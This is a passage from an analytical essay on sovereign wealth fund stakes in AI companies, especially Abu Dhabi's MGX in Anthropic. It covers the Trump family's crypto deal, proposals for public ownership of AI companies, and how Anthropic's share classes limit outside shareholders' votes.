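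A critic can also object that some partners are unacceptable even if refusing them changes nothing. In his line about bad people benefiting from success, Amodei argues against a stricter rule than most critics hold. Every successful company enriches some bad people through pension funds, suppliers and customers it will never hear of, but in a private funding round it chooses which investors to accept. It is responsible for those choices in a way that it isn't for what happens to its shares afterwards.

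Since November 2026, Anthropic has had the stronger reply that a listed company cannot choose its shareholders. This is a good answer about future purchases but does little to excuse the earlier ones. At the first day's close, MGX was ahead by $20 billion. Nearly all of that gain must have come from shares it bought before the public offering, when Anthropic could have refused the investment, because a fund that had bought every share in the offering at $83 would have been ahead by only about $16 billion.

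One company's refusal would also have hurt Abu Dhabi very little, because MGX could have put the money into OpenAI or xAI. A refusal by the whole industry would have hurt more, but there isn't much precedent for one lasting. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Sam Altman left the board of Neom, a Saudi city project. Powers writes that the backlash in Silicon Valley soon faded and business resumed.

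### A company that warns of authoritarian AI

This objection is mostly about Anthropic, which has said more than its rivals about keeping powerful AI out of authoritarian hands. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and could use AI to abuse their own people. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries, and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. The Decoder set this argument beside his later message about Gulf money.

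*Anthropic Is Lining up a New Slate of Investors* (Rooney, 2024) reported that Anthropic refused Saudi money that year, a decision that fits those worries. But the company did not hold Abu Dhabi's Mubadala to the same national security test, though Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi are both ruled by unelected monarchs. There may be a security case for treating them differently, but Anthropic has never published one, so outsiders can't tell what rule it was following.

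No Saudi fund appears in the rounds Anthropic has announced since, but some Saudi money may have reached the company indirectly. Powers lists Coatue, which co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, among the investment firms that PIF's Sanabil has backed. It is not publicly known whether the Coatue funds that bought the shares held any of Sanabil's money.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China published in May, restated the company's position that responsibility for the most capable AI "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". Later that month, Anthropic announced the $65 billion round in which MGX invested. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused the company of a double standard, noting that the paper did not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in it. He also wrote that Anthropic seldom acknowledged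 the stake in public, which is a little unfair because the company named MGX in its funding announcements in February and May.

Biddle could have made more of Anthropic's claim that American developers are ahead of Chinese ones partly because of "a colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing". Some of that financing came from Abu Dhabi and Qatar, so the democracies' lead, as Anthropic describes it, depends partly on money from authoritarian governments.

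Anthropic answers with Amodei's distinction between owning shares and controlling the technology. Its spokesperson Christopher Nulty took the same position in 2025, telling WIRED (*Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*) that the supply chain for developing frontier models should be on American soil and that the company believed in sharing AI's benefits. Amodei told staff that selling Claude in the Middle East was a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use. The 2028 paper's stated reason for concentrating on China is that it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the frontier.

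These answers make the position consistent in principle, but they fit Amodei's 2024 essay less well. He wanted countries outside the democratic coalition to earn a share of the benefits by supporting the coalition's strategy. MGX bought its share, and Anthropic is not known to have asked the UAE for anything besides money.

A consistent position does not restore the company's credibility either. When Anthropic names China as the main danger, readers have to judge whether it would have written the same thing about the Gulf if it had no Gulf shareholders. It probably would have said much the same about China, whose laboratories compete with it directly and whose government does everything the paper describes. A new shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi would be a harder case. Anthropic lobbied against large Gulf computing clusters before it took MGX's money, so a public objection to the next one would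 be good evidence that its views haven't changed because of the investment. Silence would be difficult to interpret. In the meantime, Anthropic could weaken Biddle's criticism with little effort by listing its state shareholders in every paper it publishes about authoritarian governments.

### National strategy

Critics say that state funds buy and hold shares to serve their governments' purposes as well as to earn a return. The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from IE University in Madrid, whose researchers collected the direct investments that sovereign funds made between July 2024 and December 2025, using Crunchbase, Bloomberg, the funds' announcements and other published sources. They found 391 investments, 17 percent fewer than in the previous eighteen months, but the deals were worth $404 billion, 91 percent more than before.

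Javier Capapé, who edited the study, concluded that governments increasingly use the funds "to deploy national strategies" (quoted in Euronext, *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities*). He said AI accounted for about a third of the total, and called the figures "only the tip of the iceberg" because many state investments are never made public (Eastmoney, *地缘政治重塑投资版图 主权财富基金加码AI并转向国家战略*, 2026).

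The study's figures are a decent guide to which deals the funds join but a poor guide to how much they spend, because the researchers normally record the value of the whole deal, including other investors' money. If two funds join the same deal, the researchers count two investments but count the deal's value once. Anthropic's $13 billion Series F therefore appears in full, although GIC and QIA were only two of its many investors. The study's summary describes MGX as having $41.5 billion in "identifiable commitments", but this total includes two OpenAI transactions of $6.6 billion each, in which MGX was one buyer among several.

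The differences between funds are more useful than the totals.

| Fund | Investments | Value of those deals, including other investors' money | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temasek (Singapore) | 71 | $41 billion | Mostly smaller stakes in growing companies, across finance, health, technology and consumer goods |
| GIC (Singapore) | 67 | $106 billion | A wide spread of sectors, including Anthropic |
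| QIA (Qatar) | 44 | $77 billion | Nine deals in AI, computing, robotics or quantum technology; also finance and sport |
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | 20 | $80 billion | Eleven Saudi projects or joint ventures; the $55 billion buyout of the games company Electronic Arts |
| Government Pension Fund Global (Norway) | 18 | $23 billion | Almost entirely infrastructure, property and renewable energy |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | 9 | $42 billion | AI developers and data centres, plus the crypto exchange Binance and TikTok's US business |

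PIF and MGX appear to invest in service of a national plan. More than half of PIF's deals were in Saudi Arabia, and nearly everything MGX bought was connected to AI. GIC's investments look like those of a large private investment firm. Norway's fund took no part in the AI rounds. The objection is therefore strong against MGX and PIF, weaker against QIA, and weak against the two Singaporean funds. A company that accepted the objection could still take GIC's money while turning down MGX's.

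Singapore is also hard to classify as authoritarian or democratic. It holds regular elections, but the same party has governed since 1959 and the state restricts protest and the press. A company that wanted money only from full democracies would have to turn down Singapore's GIC too, regardless of the fund's portfolio.

The researchers judged that sovereign funds acted as sponsors or anchor investors, rather than taking a small share alongside others, in over half of the 72 investments in deals above $1 billion. The clearest examples come from outside AI, such as PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts, while in the AI rounds the funds bought small stakes. IE University also states that the largest AI rounds "no longer close without sovereign capital". Sovereign funds did take part in those rounds, but that doesn't show the rounds would have failed without them, and at Anthropic and OpenAI other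 investors supplied most of the money.

The study's figures on timing suggest that sovereign funds were not investing to gain influence. They had invested in 62 percent of the world's private companies worth more than $50 billion, but in only 7 percent of those worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. Of their 1,171 venture investments between 2020 and 2025, just 3 percent went to companies that were worth less than $1 billion at the time and later passed that mark. A government that wanted a say in AI companies would do better to buy early, when a few hundred million dollars could get it a tenth of the business. However, the funds may have bought late because they had so much money to invest. The typical deal that QIA and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority joined was worth $188 million, which is far too big for a young start-up.

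The funds' own association, the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF 2026), gives a milder account of their motives. It describes its members as long-term investors who are concentrating on fewer, trusted markets because the world has become less predictable. The association has an interest in describing them this way, but the two accounts are compatible, because protecting a country's savings is also a national aim, and a harmless one for the companies involved. Critics would need evidence of a more troubling aim, such as gaining technology or leverage, and a list of deals isn't enough to show one.

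Abu Dhabi seems to treat its shares as part of its diplomacy. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic's listing coincided with an Emirati delegation's efforts to deepen ties with American companies. The American government has mostly welcomed this. IE University notes that MGX was one of the few Gulf state investors Washington would accept when it wanted TikTok's US operations separated from their Chinese owner, though how reassuring that is depends on the officials who accepted it.

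### Payments to politicians

In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The Trump family founded World Liberty, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the purchase a year later, citing company documents and people familiar with the matter. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed it. The two men who signed for the buyer also held top posts at G42.

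The price implied that World Liberty was worth about $1.02 billion when its only product was its own cryptocurrency. Bloomberg, citing the *Journal*, reported that $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs. A July 2026 letter to the Senate's leaders, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), cites Trump's financial disclosure as showing that he personally received $263 million. That is consistent with the *Journal*'s figures. If the second $250 million was split like the first, the family's entities received about $374 million, and Trump's part was 70 percent of it.

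MGX then invested $2 billion in Binance and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that World Liberty promises to exchange for dollars. Powers mistakenly describes this as an investment in World Liberty itself, but World Liberty still benefited. The issuer of a stablecoin holds the dollars that back it and normally keeps the interest, which on $2 billion at 4 percent would be $80 million a year.

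World Liberty announced the arrangement in May 2025. The Hill reports that within weeks, the White House agreed to give the UAE access to huge numbers of advanced AI chips, many of them for G42. Witkoff worked on the chip agreement. According to Fortune (2025), in August he still owned stakes in two other businesses that appeared to deal in crypto.

World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any claim that the sale was connected to the administration's chip decisions was "100% false". The company also objected that nobody would hold another private American business to such a standard. A White House spokesperson said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were no conflicts of interest. The company and the White House were still denying any conflict in late November 2026, when a Democratic lawmaker questioned the timing again, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's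 $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

No published document shows that Trump or Witkoff traded chips for money. There is also some evidence that the chip policy had other causes. Powers notes that Saudi Arabia, which has no known stake in World Liberty, also got permission to import advanced chips. Trump's advisers had argued openly for selling American technology to the Gulf before China could.

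The White House's denial is much weaker on the conflict of interest. A trust run by Trump's children doesn't stop him from knowing who paid or from receiving the $263 million he disclosed. A conflict exists when an official has a private reason to favour one side, whether or not he acts on it. Trump had such a reason when his administration decided what Tahnoon's companies could buy.

Later events have put more regulators in the same position. In February 2026, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to find out whether the World Liberty stake needed a national security review, Reuters (2026) reports. Bessent heads CFIUS, the committee that carries out such reviews, and Trump can dismiss him. The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) reports that by August, Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49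 percent of a company World Liberty had set up to own a bank. A federal banking regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic and OpenAI have no known part in these dealings, and they can fairly reply that they don't choose the president's business partners. But their shareholder MGX has the same chairman as the group that paid the Trump family, and officials who work for Trump would decide on MGX's investments. The companies therefore can't offer Washington's approval as strong evidence that MGX's money is safe to take. They would have to apply their own test, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it turned down Saudi money. This problem is specific to Abu Dhabi's money, since neither GIC nor Norway's fund is known to have paid the president's family.

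## The case for a stake held by the company's own government

Abu Dhabi has made billions of dollars on paper from Anthropic, while the United States government, which regulates the company, is not known to own any of it. During 2026 a left-wing senator, President Trump and several AI companies suggested ways to give the American public a share. Some mainly want the public to profit from AI. Others also want the government to have votes it could use to make the companies safer, which requires a different kind of share.

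### Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont made the most far-reaching proposal. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax of half the stock of any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

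The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury, and a seven-member commission would manage and vote them. The president would nominate the members from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. Labour, AI safety, privacy, public safety and fund management would each have a representative. Sanders also promised the government a voting seat on the companies' boards in his original article, according to the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

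The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents. But the bill would also let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing, which would reduce the payments.

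It is less clear where the fund would find $350 billion in cash every year. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years, and the commission would lose votes it was set up to use.

Most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers and cloud companies rather than the best-known AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were together worth about $3.6 trillion at their valuations in the first half of 2026, and half of that is only about a quarter of the fund. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI, so that the public owned half of the AI part alone. Google's AI business would then lose the search profits that pay for its models and would need outside investors, as Anthropic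 and OpenAI do. Gulf funds would be obvious candidates if they were still willing to buy after the tax had halved their existing stakes.

Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. This is only partly true. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose, but as half owner it would bear half of any fall in a company's value, and the payments would shrink accordingly.

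Critics told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if Americans continued to run it or most of its shareholders stayed the same. But a founder could start the next company in London or Singapore. Investors in any young American AI company would also know that half of it would go to the government once its AI sales reached $200 million, so they would pay less for its shares from the beginning.

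Mollenkamp (2026) judged in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to become law under Republicans. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The White House talks and OpenAI's proposal

Trump was also interested. On June 5 he told reporters about a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on the economics. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cited a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and the profits might pay for a dividend to households. The size of the stake was undecided and, as far as is known, officials and OpenAI had not settled who would vote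 the shares. No decision had become public by early December.

In April, OpenAI had published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in a mix of long-term assets, including AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could distribute the returns to citizens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI left the financing to be worked out. This is a large gap, because a fund that borrows money to buy shares is very different from one that is given them. Sanders's summary also credits Anthropic with proposing national wealth funds "with stakes in AI", but the phrase comes from a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects, not from a worked-out plan.

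Shares donated to the government would bring the company no cash, so they would not replace Gulf money. The company would still need investors to pay for its computers.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On October 18, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

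The arrangement is a gift from the company. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so no government would hold the shares and no citizen would have a right to the money. Probably nobody would vote the shares, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls.

Until the fund gives away or sells shares, very little will have changed, because Anthropic will own the fund that holds 5 percent of Anthropic. The fund's rules will determine how binding the commitment is, and in late October Anthropic had not yet said who would oversee the fund, who would receive the money or what the baseline was. It promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months. EconoTimes reports that, according to the Associated Press, such a company has to disclose less than a charitable foundation does.

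Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX for every child in America in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). If he keeps the promise, the children will own their shares directly, rather than through a fund or government.

| Proposal | What would change hands | Who would hold it | Who would vote it | Where the returns would go | Status |
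|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of each large AI company | A trust fund at the Treasury | A seven-member commission | Payments to residents; health care, education and housing | Introduced in June; not law |
| White House talks | Donated shares, amount undecided | The government or a fund it sets up | Undecided | Perhaps a dividend to households | Discussed in June; no decision known |
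| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A mix of assets, financing undecided | A public fund | Unclear | Citizens | Policy paper, April |
| Anthropic's fund | 5 percent of Anthropic, possibly rising | A company that Anthropic owns | Probably nobody | Nonprofits or chosen groups | Announced in October; awaiting stockholder approval at last report |
| Musk's promise | One SpaceX share per child | The children | The children's guardians, presumably | The children | Promised for 2027 |

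### What 5 percent of Anthropic is worth

Anthropic was worth about $1.49 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). This fully diluted value includes shares the company expects to issue to staff and others, and implies a total of about 18 billion shares. Five percent would be about 900 million shares worth $74.5 billion, or about $218 for each of 342 million residents. If Anthropic's 5 percent applies only to the shares already issued, the stake would be worth somewhat less.

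The $218 would be each person's share of the capital. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year, as Sanders proposes, would send each resident about $11 a year. Even a stake of half of Anthropic would pay each resident only about $109 a year. A stake in one company therefore can't do much for an average household, although $74.5 billion could do a lot for a smaller group, such as workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

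The stake's value would also fluctuate a lot. It was worth about $255 per resident at the first day's close of $97.17 and about $233 at the next day's close of $88.91, the price Zinner gives.

Anthropic's formula would let the fund grow faster than the company. If the baseline were the value at the offer price, a 50 percent rise would make the company worth $2.24 trillion. The board could then raise the fund's stake to 7 percent, though it would not have to add anything. A 7 percent stake would be worth $156 billion, more than twice the original amount.

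### What ownership adds to taxes and laws

A government can already tax a company's profits and regulate its conduct, so supporters of a stake have to explain what owning shares would add.

The federal government takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, which works much like a non-voting share. Adding a 5 percent stake would raise the public's claim to about 25 percent of pre-tax profits, and Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. The best argument for shares over a higher tax rate is that a fast-growing company may go for years without much taxable profit while its shares become enormously valuable. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of how it accounted for its convertible notes. If the public had owned shares, it would still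 have become richer that year.

Zuckerman notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that economists from left and right have objected to the idea because a country with a budget deficit would have to borrow to set up a wealth fund. This is a good argument against buying shares, but a weaker one if the shares are free. Even with free shares, a government that keeps them instead of selling them to reduce its debt is in effect betting borrowed money on AI.

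Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and there is a better argument for ownership as a way to do this than the one he makes. An owner of half of every American AI company would not share Amodei's fear of falling behind rivals, because it would not care much which company was ahead. It could vote for all of them to slow down together, while competition law might stop the companies from agreeing to this themselves. It could also act without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

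But the votes might not be enough. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would carry only about a quarter of the general vote, because its founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of it. The same owner would also profit if the companies stopped competing on price. And no American shareholder can slow a Chinese developer.

### Owning the companies it regulates

Suppose Sanders's fund exists and a safety agency is considering a strict rule that would lower the value of AI companies by a tenth. The fund would lose $700 billion, and the next annual payment would fall by about $100 a person. Every voter would see what the rule cost them but not the accident it prevented.

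Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil money. The dividend was $1,000 each in 2025, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising bigger ones.

The conflict of interest depends on the size of the stake. If the government owned 5 percent of Anthropic and nothing else, a rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would reduce the annual payment by about a dollar per person. No official would weaken a safety rule over that. But a stake that small wouldn't help the regulator much either, because the government couldn't outvote the other shareholders.

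Favouritism depends more on how evenly the government holds its stakes. If only OpenAI donated shares, officials would have a reason to give it contracts that might have gone to Anthropic. Sanders's tax would avoid this among the large companies by taking half of each, but the government would still have a reason to favour them over smaller competitors in which it owned nothing.

The Trump administration has already taken stakes in companies in other industries, and two of them show how differently a government can structure its ownership. In August 2025 Trump called on the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government about 10 percent of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants, most of which the government had already awarded. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. At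 U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share" that carries vetoes over plant closures and other decisions but no claim on profits. When the company planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant in September 2025, the administration reportedly invoked its veto and the company backed down.

A golden share would suit a government that wanted AI companies to be safer, because it gives the government control without a reason to protect the share price. An Intel-style stake would suit one that wanted money for the public. Combining the money and the votes, as Sanders would, creates the worst conflict of interest. The U.S. Steel case is also a warning that presidents would use the vetoes for their own priorities, which might be jobs in a swing state rather than safety. The Intel case suggests that a company that "donates" shares to a government with power over its business may not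 have had much choice.

### Whether the companies are buying insurance

Zuckerman, writing in August, was more suspicious of the companies than of the government. He argued that a fund may simply protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that held their donated shares would lose money whenever they did, so it would have a reason to soften rules, keep Chinese models out and step in if the companies ran short of cash.

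The argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI discussed donating shares to the government itself, and by autumn it was struggling to raise money. Anthropic had far more cash after its listing, and the government would own no part of its fund. Anthropic may still have hoped that a voluntary 5 percent contribution would reduce support for a compulsory 50 percent one.

The idea also seems to predate the need for protection. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, written before ChatGPT, Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their value each year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. He may have believed in the idea then and found it convenient later. The terms of any White House deal would be better evidence of its purpose than anyone's motives. A donation would look like a gift if the company got nothing in return, but like an attempt to buy protection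 if it came with a ban on state AI laws.

Supporters have replies to these worries, but each has drawbacks. Non-voting shares would stop officials from using votes to interfere, but the government would lose that leverage over safety and keep its financial interest. Sending the money to citizens would keep politicians from spending it on their friends, but it would give millions of voters a reason to oppose strict rules. Sanders's bill bars using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, though Congress could still bail them out with other money.

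Independent trustees are a more promising answer. Sanders's commissioners would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the president would choose them. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let Trump remove members of several supposedly independent boards while they challenged their dismissals in court. The commission would have to pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, so it could justify almost any vote by citing one of these goals.

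Norway, which Sanders's office cites as a model, deals with the conflict more simply. Its oil fund, which manages over $2 trillion, invests only abroad, so it doesn't own shares in the companies that Norway regulates. An American fund that held shares in American AI companies would not have that protection.

### Public pension funds

Some American public bodies already have money in these companies. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stood to profit from Anthropic long before any of the wealth fund proposals could take effect. These plans often invest in private companies through venture capital firms, and since November they have been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange. They also have a lot of money in AI through index funds. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies, all heavily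 invested in AI, account for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

Pension plans have less of a conflict of interest than a national fund would. They buy their shares at the market price, and their trustees have a legal duty to the plan's members. They also spread their money over thousands of companies, so a single AI company is a small part of any plan's assets. Some conflict remains because state governments pass AI laws.

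Public pension plans are a poor way to share AI's profits with everyone. People who have never worked for a state or city are not members, and members may gain little. Most plans promise a pension based on salary and years of service, so gains on a stake in Anthropic would mainly reduce taxpayers' contributions.

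## How much influence a minority shareholder gains over an AI company

A shareholder with 2 percent of a company is entitled to 2 percent of its payouts, but its influence can range from none to far more than 2 percent. That depends on who holds the other votes, the terms of its contracts and whether the company needs anything else from it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, a state fund's voting shares give it almost no power because someone else already has control. Any influence the funds have over these companies comes through other channels that are harder to see.

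### The channels of influence

Shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. The board and executives decide which models to train and which governments to sell to, so a shareholder's vote affects those decisions only through the choice of directors.

A board seat gives a minority shareholder much more influence than shares alone. Directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve the largest contracts and read papers that shareholders never see. A director nominated by a fund owes a legal duty to the company and can't lawfully put the fund first, but can argue the fund's case at board meetings. Some investors get an observer instead, who attends meetings and reads the papers but can't vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition authorities were examining the two companies'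 relationship.

An investor may also have a veto, usually a clause that requires its consent before the company does certain things, such as selling itself. The investor can't use a veto to force the company to act, but it can demand concessions in return for its consent. OpenAI could not complete its 2025 restructuring without Microsoft's agreement. After most of a year of negotiation, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the new company and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

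Information rights entitle an investor to figures the public doesn't get, typically quarterly accounts and the annual budget. The budget shows the investor when the company will next run short of cash, and so when it is more likely to agree to a request. A stock market listing limits this access, since American securities rules stop a listed company from giving important news to favoured shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

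An investor can influence a company that hopes for future money from it, even without a contract, which is why Amodei warned his staff about that hope. The amount of influence depends on how easily the company could replace the investor. GIC was one of six firms that co-led Anthropic's May round, so Anthropic could probably have managed without any one of them. OpenAI had no lead investor for its autumn round, and a fund that offered to lead it would have had more influence than it could have gained by investing the same amount in March.

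Investors can also threaten to sell. Judging by its paper gain, MGX owns more than 206 million Anthropic shares, at least 18 percent of the number Anthropic sold in its public offering. Selling that many quickly would push the price down and hurt employees who hold shares, but it would hurt MGX most, so the threat isn't very credible.

Finally, an investor may also have influence through doing business with the company. MGX was one of the original equity partners in Stargate, the American data centre project that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025, so OpenAI has turned to it for data centres as well as money. Humain agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with xAI two months before investing $3 billion in the company. A supplier or landlord can delay a delivery or seek to renegotiate a price whether or not it owns shares.

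### The votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary investors | Yes | One per share; 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
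| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to help keep it to its public mission. Zinner found from the final prospectus that the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the "general vote" elects the other three. The general vote also covers most other matters that come before shareholders.

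A state fund that owned 3 percent of the Class A shares would hold about 1.5 percent of the general vote, because Class A carries 49.9 percent of that vote. Roughly a third of all shares are Class N, so the fund would own about 2 percent of Anthropic's equity, which is close to the likely size of MGX's stake.

Even 1.5 percent overstates the fund's power. A block of votes matters only if it can change the outcome, and no outside shareholder's block can do that here. If every Class A shareholder voted against the founders, the founders' single share would still win by 50.1 to 49.9. The fund can't elect a director even with the support of every other outside shareholder. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A votes would usually not affect the result, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

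The founders' actual margin is wider because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that the seven own about 240 million each, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares in total, so the founders must own at least 9 percent of Class A. If they vote together, they have at least 54 percent of the general vote. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements filed with the prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

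Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, hold two of the three board seats that the general vote fills. The company had not named the third director by late September, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Shareholders have no say over the four seats that the Trust fills. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. In October the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

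### When a fund's votes could count

Lichtenberg explains one exception, which applies when no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their share. That share is then divided in proportion to the Class A votes, so a fund with 3 percent of Class A would have 3 percent of the general vote rather than 1.5 percent. Seven people voting yes or no can't tie, so this would require an abstention or a departure.

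The founders lose their share of the general vote once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then hold the entire general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would need several years to replace the directors they could vote on. The Trust would still choose most of the board.

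Delaware law adds two rights that the founders can't outvote. A charter change that specifically harms Class A shares generally needs approval in a separate Class A vote, where the fund would have its full 3 percent. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance these interests if they own at least $2 million of its shares, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which any state fund could afford. But courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a lawsuit could inconvenience the company but would give the fund little control over it.

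Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out from the charter that holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that investors in funding rounds usually receive, elected one of the seven directors. For matters listed in a secret agreement, an earlier charter also allowed the company to require approval from either that director or 61 percent of the board, meaning five of the seven directors. If GIC, QIA or MGX held voting preferred shares, each had a small say in choosing one director who might have been able to hold up some decisions.

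Large groups of shareholders could also have weakened the Trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough supermajority could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not said how large. It was therefore unclear whether a few big investors would have been enough. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust, which would mean state funds have no part in that decision.

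In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted shareholders to accept this loss of power by approving the founders' control. The Information's earlier *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had described the purpose as protecting the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The new structure took effect, so investors who might have wanted a say in Anthropic either agreed to give it up or lacked the votes to keep it. That fits the funds' description of themselves as financial investors, although any shareholder expecting a very profitable listing had a strong reason not to oppose the change.

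The founders' control protects Anthropic from a hostile shareholder, but it also means anyone who wants to influence the company needs to persuade only a few people. Four of the seven founders decide how the controlling share votes. If a fund privately persuaded them, the other shareholders could not outvote them, and only the Trust's directors could stand in the way.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

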